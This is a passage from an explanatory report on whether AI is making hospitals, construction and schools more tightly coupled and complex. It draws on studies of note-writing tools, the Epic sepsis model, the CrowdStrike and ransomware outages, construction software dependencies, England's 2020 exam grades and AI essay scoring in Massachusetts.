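Tools that listen to a consultation and draft the record of it also create a shared dependency. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) examined 2,784 hospitals that use software from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic records. By June 2025, 62.6 per cent had adopted such a tool, and three products made up more than 80 per cent of the installations. The researchers counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had installed a tool or was installing one, so the true share may be lower.

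An outage at the largest of the three suppliers of AI note-writing tools could affect hundreds of hospitals at once. Doctors can still type their own notes, so an outage need not do much harm unless a clinic has filled the time the tool saves with extra appointments. Hospitals with the most patients per member of staff were the most likely to adopt a tool, at 73 per cent, compared with 62 per cent of those with the fewest. The hospitals that rely on these tools may therefore be the ones where doctors have the least time to type notes during an outage.

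Some staff depend on AI tools that their managers do not know about. TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness* describes a 2026 survey of 202 American health workers by the equipment maker Philips. When their employer's AI tools did not meet their needs, 72 per cent turned to personal ones. If a hospital does not know that its staff are using a tool, it cannot prepare for the tool's failure or easily trace a mistake back to it. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 27 per cent of clinicians said that their organisation had published a policy on generative AI.

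### Hospital failures that did not involve AI

The best evidence of how failures spread through health care comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect on American hospitals by regularly checking which hospital systems responded over the internet. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34 per cent) had disruptions that day.

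The researchers found 1,098 disrupted services, of which 239 were directly related to patient care, such as access to scans and fetal monitoring. More than half of the total were either unrelated to care or impossible to identify. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent of the outages lasted more than two days.

Some of these systems would probably have failed anyway, though far fewer. One of the two kinds of scan found 128 failures on the day of the update, compared with an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks. Tully and colleagues studied only hospitals that use Epic's records and did not measure harm to patients.

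*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports 8,647 crashes among the roughly 14,500 devices of a nine-hospital group in North Carolina. A restart fixed most of them, but technicians had to repair 729 by hand. The record system kept running despite the crashes, partly because few people were using it when the update arrived just after midnight. Nurses could also give medication using mobile phones that the group had introduced in the preceding months for everyday care and communication.

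Dennis and colleagues, who work for the group, say that care continued with minimal disruption. They also admit that more than two hours passed between the first reports and the call to the executive in charge. On a busy weekday morning, the same delay could have disrupted care much more.

The CrowdStrike failure reached hospitals through software they shared, but trouble can also spread from one hospital to another, as it did after a ransomware attack in San Diego County in 2021. On 1 May, criminals disabled the computers of four hospitals that handled about a quarter of the county's inpatients. Ambulances went to other hospitals while staff worked on paper for weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened at two nearby emergency departments whose own computers were working normally.

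| Combined figures for the two departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks during | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Emergency alerts for possible strokes | 59 | 103 | 65 |

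Visits rose by only 15 per cent, but more than twice as many patients gave up waiting. Because one hospital can take over from another, strain also spreads between them, as with the overloaded pumps described earlier. The departments still protected their most urgent patients, and people with suspected strokes did not wait longer than before for a brain scan. Visits stayed well above their earlier level after the attack ended, so some of the extra demand may have had another cause.

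The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare did its damage more slowly. The company handles 15 billion transactions a year for American health care, including insurance checks, prescriptions and payments. On 21 February, criminals encrypted much of its system. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals taken about three weeks later. Seventy-four per cent reported a direct effect on patient care, often because they could not get an insurer's approval for treatment. Two-thirds said switching to another company was difficult or very difficult. The association represents hospitals, and hospitals in trouble may have been more likely to answer.

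The damage depended on each hospital's buffers and substitutes. A later account from the American Hospital Association lists cash reserves and the use of more than one supplier among the factors that mattered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes one health system whose pharmacies gave a free three-day emergency supply to patients who could not afford the cash price, and supplied inhalers without knowing whether anyone would pay for them. By taking on this financial risk, the pharmacies kept the payment failure from disrupting patients' care.

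Much of the missing money arrived late. *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a study of organisations that received emergency advances from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Medicare revenue at 476 hospitals fell sharply until the end of March, then rose above the previous year's level in April and May. A hospital with two months' cash could wait for the late payments, but one with two weeks' cash might be unable to pay its staff. The advances were meant to fill this gap, but *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) reports that they failed to reach hundreds of rural and independent hospitals.

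These three events show that parts of health care are tightly coupled to their computers and to one another. None began with a mistake by AI, so they are not evidence that AI tightened the coupling.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a natural target for prediction because it needs prompt treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Epic sells hospitals a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their medical record and alerts staff.

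The first version performed badly in several independent tests. In the best known, University of Michigan researchers reported in 2021 that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. The usual measure of performance is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the first version's AUC varied widely between places, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

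Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The first version used a fixed formula, while the second trains on each hospital's own data, which may also make its mistakes differ more between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It was clearly better than the first, but its performance still varied considerably between the health systems, and staff received a great many alerts, most of them false alarms.

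A model can rank patients well by their risk of sepsis and still raise mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it. If a model catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950, it raises 135 alerts, and only about 30 per cent are correct. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each one, the alerts take 22.5 hours, almost 16 of them spent on false alarms. A ward with spare staff may find this worthwhile, since 40 patients could get treatment sooner. On a full ward, the nurse has to take the time from other patients or start ignoring alerts.

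The second version may also create a feedback loop, because its inputs include the drugs and procedures a patient has already received. If a doctor suspects an infection and prescribes antibiotics, the prescription itself may raise the score. A resulting alert would seem to confirm the doctor's suspicion while adding little new evidence. Many tests of sepsis models use only each patient's highest score, which may come after staff have begun treatment, so a model can do well in them without giving an early warning.

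The Epic model only advises staff. If nurses watch their patients as closely as before, the model adds a check, and a patient it misses is no worse off than without it. If nurses start to take the absence of an alert as reassurance, a missed case can delay treatment. The accuracy tests cannot distinguish these situations because they measure the model's predictions, not staff behaviour.

### Errors in AI-written records

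A mistake in a medical record can spread from one document to another. Suppose a note-writing tool transcribes "no longer takes warfarin" as "takes warfarin" (a drug that prevents blood clots). Another tool may copy the mistake into a summary of the patient's chart, and a third into the discharge instructions. A doctor who compares the instructions with the summary would find that they agree, because both come from the same wrong note.

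The quality of the doctor's review matters as much as the accuracy of the tool. If a hospital produces 1,000 notes a day and 2 per cent of the drafts contain a serious mistake, doctors who catch 90 per cent of those 20 mistakes let 2 through. If a better tool makes half as many mistakes, but doctors trust it more and catch only 50 per cent, 5 mistakes a day enter the record, which is more than with the less accurate tool.

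These figures are invented, and good measurements are scarce. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* says that most studies of note-writing tools have measured how much time and effort they save, and calls for research on the quality of the notes and the effects on patients. The surveys by Philips and Wolters Kluwer record what clinicians say they do and worry about, but do not track errors from a note to an order and then to a patient.

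The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, found cases in which hospitals' generative AI tools gave inaccurate information or unhelpful replies to patients, and some hospitals paused or limited use of the tools. This is a sign of loose coupling, because staff noticed the problem and had other ways to do the work. The report does not include the number of mistakes that went unnoticed.

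AI may also prevent errors. In the Philips survey, about 27 per cent of health workers said that it had helped them identify or prevent a possible medical error at least three times in the previous three months. However, 65 per cent said that they had needed to correct AI-generated misinformation that patients had picked up, which took time away from other care. Both figures rely on respondents' memory and come from a company that sells health technology, so neither can show whether AI prevents more errors than it causes.

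Agents that act without waiting for approval would tighten the coupling more directly. Most evidence about them still comes from experiments that put no real patients at risk, such as the simulated clinic and the sepsis program described earlier.

### Shorter queues and what hospitals do with them

AI can restore slack by reducing the time patients wait. At Northwestern Medicine, it drafts reports for radiologists to review, which has shortened review times and helped the hospital handle a growing number of scans. Ercole cites stronger evidence from a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI took over one defined diagnostic task from people and specialist clinics became more productive. Ercole stresses that the gain depended on how the clinics divided the work as well as on the model's ability.

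Even a modest increase in speed can shorten a queue greatly. The table applies the simple queue model from earlier to an imaginary radiologist.

| Situation | Scans arriving per hour | Scans the radiologist can read per hour | Average time to a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4.8 | 5 | 5 hours |
| AI drafts, same number of scans | 4.8 | 6 | 50 minutes |
| AI drafts, more scans | 5.8 | 6 | 5 hours |
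| More scans, but the AI has failed | 5.8 | 5 | Grows until the AI returns |

In the second situation, the hospital is more loosely coupled than before. Patients get results sooner, and if the AI fails, the wait gradually returns to its earlier length. In the third, the hospital scans about a fifth more patients, which may do a lot of good, but the wait is as long as before and the radiologist can no longer keep up without the AI.

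Hospitals seem to do some of both. In the Philips survey, 49 per cent of health workers said AI saved them time, an average of 132 hours a year. That is about two and a half hours a week, enough for seven more 20-minute appointments. Many used the time to keep up with research, and 35 per cent reported a better work-life balance. But 36 per cent said they could see more patients because of AI. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 61 per cent of clinicians said generative AI let them spend more time on patient care, which could mean longer appointments or more of them.

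AI can also strengthen a hospital's financial buffer. About 1,000 hospitals use Epic's software to draft appeals when insurers refuse to pay. Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, adopted similar tools and reported a 3 per cent increase in overturned refusals, worth an estimated $12 million a year. A hospital that adds some of this money to its reserves can last longer through an interruption like the one at Change Healthcare.

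Ercole argues that a language model can save doctors time searching for information but create more checking for other people. This may still be worthwhile, because doctors' time is scarce, but it means that a hospital cannot judge its slack by looking at doctors alone. The argument is plausible but was not tested by Ercole's study, which used a language model to help classify descriptions of health care jobs and did not measure what happened in hospitals.

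### How far AI has moved hospitals on the chart

AI has probably moved hospitals toward the complex end of Perrow's chart. Many of them now depend on the same few note-writing products, staff use tools that managers do not know about, and one model's output can become another's input. The first two changes are well documented, while the third follows from how widely clinicians use AI to write and summarise records. How often these connections cause problems is unknown.

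The case that AI has made hospitals more tightly coupled is weaker. Full wards and failures of ordinary software show that hospitals can become tightly coupled. Some clinicians use AI to see more patients, which may leave hospitals with less slack, but others report having more time, and an overall loss of slack has not been shown. There is no good evidence yet of an AI error that spread through records and orders to harm many patients. Researchers could test whether AI reduces slack by comparing bed occupancy, appointments per doctor and waiting times at similar hospitals before and after they adopt it.

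## Construction

Most work on a building site can stop overnight without harming anyone, but it has to be done in the right order. Electricians wire a wall before plasterers cover it and painters paint it. Dubois and Gadde (2001) conclude in *The Construction Industry as a Loosely Coupled System* that work is tightly coupled within each project, while the firms that do it are otherwise loosely coupled. The firms on a project depend closely on one another until the building is finished, then separate and may never work together again.

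On a project, specialised trades work in sequence to a deadline, and contractors overlap some stages to save time. A delay in one trade can hold up several others, and a late delivery can disrupt the whole plan. Dubois and Gadde cite research from the 1960s in which one design decision set off a chain of consequences that could force designers to change the original decision.

Much of the slack comes from outside the project. Factories need long notice for large orders, but distributors keep stock that they can deliver quickly. Each firm also needs some spare capacity, or a delay on one site would carry over to its next job. Standard parts, contracts and roles help strangers work together, since a plumber does much the same job on every site. But with such loose ties, a team breaks up when the building is finished, so what it has learned rarely reaches other firms.

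Dubois and Gadde draw mainly on a study of house-building, so their conclusions may apply less well to building a hospital or a tunnel. They take the term "coupling" from Weick and use it for any strong dependence between activities, so some of what they call tight coupling is closer to what Perrow calls complexity. Fixed sequences and short deadlines, however, are signs of tight coupling in Perrow's sense too.

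Sandberg, Löwstedt and Räisänen (2021), in *Working in a loosely coupled system*, observed and interviewed site managers at a large Swedish construction company between 2014 and 2019. The managers used spare resources from the parent company to coordinate daily work on site while keeping control themselves. They did this mostly through routine tasks that outsiders might consider trivial. Some of a project's slack may therefore depend on what one manager knows and can arrange, and a scheduling program might not include it.

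### Assembly and transformation

Perrow distinguished between processes that assemble materials and processes that transform them, such as those in a reactor or chemical plant. According to the *Book Review*, large buildings and bridges are examples of assembly. Accidents happen during their construction, but the process is usually much less complex and less tightly coupled than a transformation process, and people have a better chance of learning from what went wrong. The work is spread out, and people can see most of it directly. If a scaffold collapses, everyone nearby knows what has fallen and can keep away, and the collapse is unlikely to affect the far side of the site.

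This makes system accidents less likely, but people on building sites can still die in accidents with simple causes, such as a fall from a roof.

Dubois and Gadde cite researchers who consider construction one of the most complex of all undertakings. These researchers are referring to the number of specialised tasks and the uncertainty of each site, so a large site can be complex in their sense and still fairly linear in Perrow's.

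Construction also transforms some materials. If workers pour concrete too quickly, air bubbles can leave hollow spaces that weaken it and may not be visible from outside. Builders also routinely depart from the plans because of unexpected conditions, different materials or pressure to finish on time. If nobody records these changes, the drawings no longer match the building, and software that relies on them will have the same errors.

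### What digital tools connect

Digital tools change how quickly information and materials move through a project. The table lists five changes. Only some of them involve AI.

| Change | Use of AI | How it could loosen coupling | How it could tighten coupling or add complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared building model, in which several firms record the position and properties of each part | Not required | Designers find conflicts before anyone starts building. | Every firm may act on the same wrong measurement. |
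| Prefabrication with timed deliveries | Not required | Factory work can continue while the site is not ready. | Workers cannot easily alter a finished part, and the site keeps little stock. |
| Automatic scheduling | Sometimes | Managers can quickly plan around a delay. | The software may remove gaps that protected one trade from another's delay. |
| Site monitoring | Often, for example to recognise missing safety helmets in images | Staff learn of a problem sooner. | Staff may stop looking for problems that the cameras cannot see. |
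| Robots | Sometimes | A robot can do the work when skilled workers are scarce. | An error in the building model can become an error in the building. |

*The challenge of AI adoption in the built environment sector*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, suggests that AI could connect firms' supply chains more closely and let firms base decisions on live data instead of a fixed plan. One executive described an AI tool that cut a task from three months to three hours. As in the payroll example, whether such a saving tightens coupling depends on what the firm does with the time.

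In 2020, the National Academy of Construction's *Coupling in Large Complex Projects* already described a trend towards closer links between supply chains and projects, without mentioning AI. It also warned of links that no single project's plan would show. For example, several projects may plan to use the same welders at different times, but if some fall behind, they may all need them at once. A scheduling tool with data from every project could warn of this clash, but the clash becomes more likely if each project uses its own tool to remove spare time from its schedule.

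Contracts can also couple work that has no physical reason to be linked. The Academy describes a plan to use a single contract for an underground railway extension, which was meant to simplify the project. The client could not award the contract until the station designs were approved, which could take two years, so tunnel work was delayed too. Splitting the work into separate contracts let tunnel work start two years earlier and improved the overall schedule by 20 per cent.

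### A moved wall, on paper and in software

Suppose an architect moves an internal wall in a new clinic by 30 centimetres to widen a corridor. The wall carries no load, and builders are due to put it up in 15 working days. The table compares two invented projects, one paper-based and one automated.

| Step | Paper-based project | Automated project |
|---|---|---|
| Design change | The architect redraws the plan and sends copies to the other firms. | The architect moves the wall in the shared model. |
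| Check by other designers | Engineers compare the plan with their own drawings during the first week. | Software checks the wall against every duct, pipe and cable within minutes. |
| Schedule and orders | The site manager talks to each trade and orders materials in the second week. | Software updates the schedule and sends the measurements to a panel factory that evening. |
| Cutting | A carpenter measures the space and cuts timber on day 15. | The factory cuts finished panels on day 1 and stores them. |
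| Installation | The carpenter builds the wall on site. | The panels arrive on day 15, and a crew puts them up. |

In its new position, the wall runs into a ventilation duct. In the paper-based project, the ventilation engineer may check an old drawing and miss the conflict. The carpenter then finds the duct in the way on day 15, and the crew loses three days while someone reroutes it. In the automated project, the software finds the conflict before anyone has cut anything.

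Suppose instead that a concrete column beside the wall stands four centimetres from its position in the plans, because builders moved it to avoid a pipe and did not record the change. The carpenter measures the actual space and cuts the timber to fit, but the factory makes its panel from the measurement in the model, so the panel does not fit. A replacement takes five days, during which the electrician and plasterer have no wall to work on.

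Automation has removed the week the engineers took for their check, the site manager's conversations and the carpenter's measurement. Losing that week does little harm, because the software does the check better than the engineers did. The carpenter's measurement was the only reliable check on the column, although nobody may have thought of it as a check. The conversations were less reliable, but someone might have mentioned the column in one of them, or asked whether the architect had moved the right wall.

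Which project does better overall depends on how often each problem occurs. Suppose a project has 100 such changes and 20 of them cause clashes. If the engineers miss half of the clashes and each missed clash wastes three days of work, the paper-based project loses 30 days. If the software misses only two, the automated project loses 6 days, 24 fewer. But the automated project also loses five days for each unrecorded difference between the model and the site, while a carpenter would lose perhaps half an hour. The automated project comes out ahead with up to four such differences but falls slightly behind with five.

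The project could keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk. If the factory needs five days to make and deliver the panels, it can wait until day 10 to start, which gives someone almost two weeks to measure the space without delaying the project. By cutting the panels on day 1, the factory gave up that time and gained nothing.

A fixed program can detect that a wall and a duct overlap, so none of this requires AI. AI might choose a new route for the duct, which would add a decision that someone has to check. It might also compare photographs of the site with the building model and find the misplaced column weeks before the panels arrive, which would loosen the coupling.

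If the change affected a load-bearing wall, the harm could be a collapse instead of a delay, so a structural engineer would need to approve the change before the software passed it on, however long the approval took.

### Shared components in construction software

Construction firms can also be connected through the software itself, because programmers usually build on free packages of code that other people maintain. *What Is Under the Hood?* (Tamanna and Uddin, 2026) examined 904 construction-related projects on GitHub, including tools for building models, scheduling, robots and site monitoring. The study used a scanner to identify the packages in each project and check them against a public database of known security flaws.

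| Result | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| Examined | 904 |
| Scanner could assess | 494 (55% of those examined) |
| At least one package with a known flaw | 395 (80% of those assessed) |
| Affected through the package postcss | 183 (46% of those with a flaw) |
| Affected through postcss, idna or both | 273 (69% of those with a flaw) |

Programmers use postcss to process the style sheets of web pages and idna to handle internet domain names, so neither of these widely shared packages has anything to do with construction. Ten families of packages together reached 90 per cent of the affected projects.

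Tamanna and Uddin call the result "coupling asymmetry", meaning that many separate tools can become exposed to the same flaw at once, but the people who would have to respond are scattered across temporary teams and unconnected firms. A contractor can check its own tools but may have no influence over the people who maintain the packages inside them. Relying on the same packages could also help, because one expert could investigate a package and share the findings with everyone who uses it.

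The first half of this idea has reasonable support, at least for public code. The second half is a proposal, since Tamanna and Uddin did not measure how well firms respond. They also caution against inferring from a shared component that failures spread from one application to another. They found a shared dependency, but the tightness of the coupling depends on the flaw. A firm may have to act within hours if criminals are already exploiting a flaw, but can probably wait if the flaw is in a package that only its programmers use.

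The figure of 80 per cent also overstates the danger, because an attacker may not be able to reach a package's known flaw in the finished program. Tamanna and Uddin cite a commercial audit that found flaws in 86 per cent of 965 software projects of all kinds, so construction may be no worse than other industries, although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. It is unclear how many of the GitHub projects construction firms use. Individuals, not organisations, owned 412 of the 494 that the scanner could assess.

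The projects that the scanner could not assess may matter more. Only 15 of the 70 robotics and automation projects listed their packages in a format it could read. If a scan of one of the other 55 reports no flaws, the project may have none, or the scanner may have been unable to detect them. Such a result is a form of indirect information, and it is most common in the software that could move heavy machinery.

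There is some evidence that widely used commercial tools share flaws too. Tamanna and Uddin cite a notice from the software company Autodesk that listed 20 vulnerabilities in one component used in several of its design programs, including AutoCAD and Revit. An attacker could have exploited the flaws by persuading someone to open a specially made file.

These findings are about software in general. One of the ten most widespread package families, torch, is a machine-learning library, but the study did not test whether any AI model gave wrong answers.

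### How much AI the industry uses

Estimates of AI use in construction range from under 12 per cent to 100 per cent, largely because surveys ask different people different questions.

Surveys of firms tend to give the lowest figures for AI use. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that 20 per cent of businesses in the European Union used AI in 2025, but that construction was among the sectors generally below 12 per cent. The National Association of Home Builders' *Builders’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most American builders of single-family homes did not use AI. Twenty per cent used it to produce advertising, and fewer than 5 per cent used it for each of ten other purposes, from designing projects to operating automated equipment.

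Individual workers report more use. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, estimate that 43.5 per cent of American construction workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 37.4 per cent a year earlier. The figure had been 51.4 per cent in the first quarter, so short-term changes may be a poor guide to the trend.

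Managers report the highest rates of AI use. The Construction Index's *AI uptake in construction projects surges to 75%* describes a 2025 survey by the Association for Project Management, in which 75 per cent of construction project professionals said their organisation used AI in projects, up from 15 per cent two years before. Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* describes a 2026 survey of 125 American construction executives and managers by the law firm Jones Walker, in which every company was using, testing or exploring AI, although "exploring" could mean very little.

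Company size may explain part of the gap. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 per cent of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20 per cent of those with four or fewer. These figures cover all industries, but a survey of construction managers could easily miss very small businesses, such as a plumber who works alone.

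Coupling depends more on what people let AI do than on how many people use it. A site manager who asks a chatbot to improve an e-mail has not connected any part of the project to another. Khaleej Times' *AI in construction* (2026) reports that only one in five of the 2,330 construction professionals surveyed by the software company PlanRadar had built AI into their work through automated processes or agents. PlanRadar sells AI tools for construction, so its respondents may use more AI than the industry as a whole.

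The same survey scored confidence in AI from −100 to +100. The average was +43 for tasks in which AI prepares work or gives advice, but only +20 for tasks in which it makes the decision, such as approving the repair of a defect. Fifty-three per cent gave AI's limited information about the site as a reason for low confidence. The misplaced column illustrates this concern, because no software could have detected it from the plans alone.

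Robots seem to be spreading faster. In a survey by the research company BuiltWorlds, reported in Contractor, 79 per cent of contractors used robots on site in 2026, up from 29 per cent in 2025. This includes contractors that were only testing them, and not every robot uses AI.

### Problems with AI so far

In the Jones Walker survey, 82 per cent of companies had experienced at least one problem related to AI. The most clearly described problem, reported at 62 per cent of companies, was employees using AI without permission in ways that involved information about the company, the project or its owner. So at least 20 per cent of companies had only other kinds of problem, but the published results do not show whether any of these affected a design, a schedule or a worker's safety.

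Unauthorised use of AI can create a hidden connection between firms. If a subcontractor puts a shared drawing into a chatbot, the chatbot's supplier may store it on terms the architect and the owner have never seen. Only 7 per cent of companies routinely included terms about AI in their contracts. Contracts are one of the main ways construction firms coordinate their work, so without such terms a firm may have no right to know that another has used AI to prepare something it relies on.

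There is very little evidence about physical harm or serious disruption from AI in construction. Pinsent Masons warns that AI could produce a plausible but wrong risk assessment, which is a reasonable concern but not evidence that an accident has happened. None of these surveys and studies documents an AI mistake that spread from a design to the building site or from one firm's work to another's. They were not designed to find such cases, and a contractor that discovers a wrong measurement has little reason to publicise it. Loose ties between firms help keep a delay on one project from reaching the next, but they also make it harder for the industry to learn whether the same mistake is happening elsewhere.

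## Education

Loose ties in schools also limit the spread of both mistakes and good ideas. Schools were an early example of a loosely coupled system. In *Loose Coupling*, Weick (1988) recalls chairing a meeting in 1975 to discuss the phrase, then writing up the discussion as the 1976 paper on schools. At the time, theorists tended to describe organisations as more unified than they were.

*Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems* (Labaree, 2023) describes American schooling as a loosely coupled system with six levels, from the federal government down to the individual student. Each level is partly independent of the one above. Classrooms also work separately from one another, so if one teacher explains fractions badly, the class next door still learns them as usual.

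Weick saw several advantages in loose coupling. Teachers can adapt to their own pupils, a breakdown in one part tends to stay there, many different ideas can survive, and the school spends less on coordination. The main drawback is slow improvement, because a teacher who finds a better way to explain fractions can't easily pass it on, nor can officials easily impose it. *Loose and Tight Coupling in Educational Organizations* (Hautala, Helander and Korhonen, 2018) reviews 32 articles and cites a 1985 study that described tightly coupled schools as effective and loosely coupled ones as average.

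Schools are loosely coupled in some ways and tightly coupled in others. Weick noted that they rarely inspect teaching closely but tightly control who may teach and who receives a certificate. A mistake in awarding grades can therefore spread much further than a bad lesson, affecting a whole country rather than one class.

Perrow called universities loosely coupled partly because they can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. *Accidents, Normal* adds that students can take many courses in different orders and master the same material in different ways. Some degrees are less flexible. Paz (2025) draws on data from engineering programmes in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* and argues that long chains of required courses turn small setbacks into cascading delays. Suppose a student has to pass four year-long maths courses in order. Even if the university as a whole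 has plenty of slack, failing the first course delays this student's graduation by a year unless the university offers a summer retake.

### Standard tests before AI

Governments were trying to make schools more tightly coupled long before generative AI. Labaree describes the American standards movement as an attempt to do this through curriculum standards and high-stakes tests. Hautala and colleagues report a wider shift towards closer management, which leaves teachers less say over the content of their work.

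These writers mostly use "tight coupling" to mean central control and standard methods, while Perrow used it to mean having little time, slack or choice. A national curriculum makes schools more alike, but a lesson cancelled by snow on Monday can still be taught on Tuesday. A national exam on a fixed date is tightly coupled in both senses.

AI and common platforms could tighten some parts of education much more than others. The table gives possible effects.

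| Function | How it could become more tightly coupled | What could keep it loose |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | One system replaces thousands of markers and releases every result at once. | Time for teachers to check results before they become final |
| Admissions | Universities fill places automatically as soon as grades arrive. | Places held back for students whose grades change |
| Detection of AI-written work | A detector's result leads straight to a penalty. | A lecturer who talks to the student first |
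| Course delivery | Materials, submissions and marks all depend on one platform. | Saved copies, e-mail and flexible deadlines |
| Classroom teaching | Teachers follow lessons that one tool writes and schedules. | Teachers who can see that a class is lost and change the lesson |

A shared tool can also repeat a mistake about the same person, as when several employers use one model to judge applicants. If an AI-writing detector reacts to something in a student's normal style, it may repeatedly flag that student's honest essays. Eight lecturers using that detector would then seem to confirm one another's suspicions.

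### England's exam grades in 2020

The clearest case of a nationwide grading failure came from a statistical model. When the pandemic led the UK to cancel its summer exams in 2020, regulators in all four nations used such models to award grades. In England, teachers submitted the grade they expected each student to get and ranked their students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, designed a model to bring these grades into line with previous years. Ofqual's *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) explained in July that the adjustments would depend on each school's past results and its current students' earlier exam results.

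English students usually take A levels at 18, and universities use the grades to select applicants. The table shows how the model changed teachers' A-level grades, using figures from Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) and Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020).

| Change to the teacher's grade | Share of 718,276 entries |
|---|---|
| Lowered by one grade | 35.6% |
| Lowered by two grades | 3.3% |
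| Lowered by more than two grades | 0.2% |
| Unchanged | 58.7% |
| Raised | 2.2% |

The model lowered about 281,000 grades. Of the 274,566 students, about 65 per cent had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

Students received these grades on 13 August. Four days later, after a public outcry, the authorities announced that each student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. For 97.8 per cent of entries, the final grade matched the teacher's. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also went back to the grades schools had submitted.

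People had written the rules that turned past results into new grades, so this was not AI in the sense used here. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) notes that people often use terms such as "algorithm", "machine learning" and "AI" interchangeably, and presents its lessons as relevant to all of them.

Students in very small groups kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous, because the model could not reliably adjust grades for so few students. Such groups made up 8.3 per cent of entries at independent schools but 0.6 per cent at sixth-form colleges, which are mostly state-funded and much larger. Compared with 2019, the share of entries graded A or above under the model rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual attributed such differences mainly to the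 small groups. It found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students, but the Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that the perception of unfairness was a key cause of the public anger.

The failure spread so widely because one model affected most grades and all students received them on the same day, when universities were using them to decide places. Few people had reviewed individual results beforehand. The regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems, but an appeals system has limited capacity. If students had appealed one in ten of the lowered grades, examiners would have had about 28,000 cases to decide while universities were filling their places.

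Recovery was quick because Ofqual had already collected teachers' grades as an input to the model and could use them instead. A future system that didn't need those grades would save teachers a lot of time, but there would be nothing to replace its results if it failed. Under the teachers' grades, the share of A-level entries graded A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, which made it harder to compare students from different years.

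### Automated marking in Massachusetts

AI did play a part in a smaller failure in Massachusetts. The state uses AI to score essays in its MCAS school tests, based on examples scored by people. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays got the wrong score. The state's education department blamed a temporary technical issue, so the fault may have been in the surrounding software rather than the AI's judgement. The department also said the problem affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

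In mid-July, a teacher in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores did not match their essays. An assistant superintendent checked three of the essays and found that one score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third was 0 out of 7 when it should have been 6. The testing company rescored the affected essays, and the state had resolved the problem by early August. Families usually receive full reports in the autumn, so most would never have seen the wrong scores.

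Each year Massachusetts sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems, which is a buffer in Perrow's sense. The buffer gave the state several weeks to correct its scores, while England had to correct its grades after students had started acting on them. The Massachusetts fault was also far smaller, so the buffer does not explain the whole difference.

The other safeguard, in which people also score 10 per cent of the essays after the AI has scored them, seems to have been less useful. If the errors fell at random, this sample of 75,000 would include about 140 of them, yet the state learned of the problem from the districts. Such a sample is good for measuring average accuracy, but 140 wrong scores barely change the average. To find the fault, someone would have to look into each large disagreement between the AI and a person.

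Some states already use machines to score most of the essays in their tests. According to the newsletter ClassCloud, a New Jersey official said that machines alone had scored about 90 per cent of the essays in the state's tests the previous year. The first person able to notice a scoring mistake may then be a teacher who knows the pupil's work.

### The Canvas shutdown of 2026

Many schools and universities run their courses through Canvas, a platform for sharing materials, handing in work and recording marks. Its owner, Instructure, detected an intruder on 29 April 2026. According to On EdTech's *Instructure is risking the trust that built Canvas*, the company notified affected institutions on 5 May. On 7 May, the intruder got in again through a second flaw and changed the pages some users saw. Instructure (2026) reports that it stopped this attack after about ten minutes, but took Canvas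 offline until it could confirm the intruder no longer had access. Canvas was fully back by 9 May.

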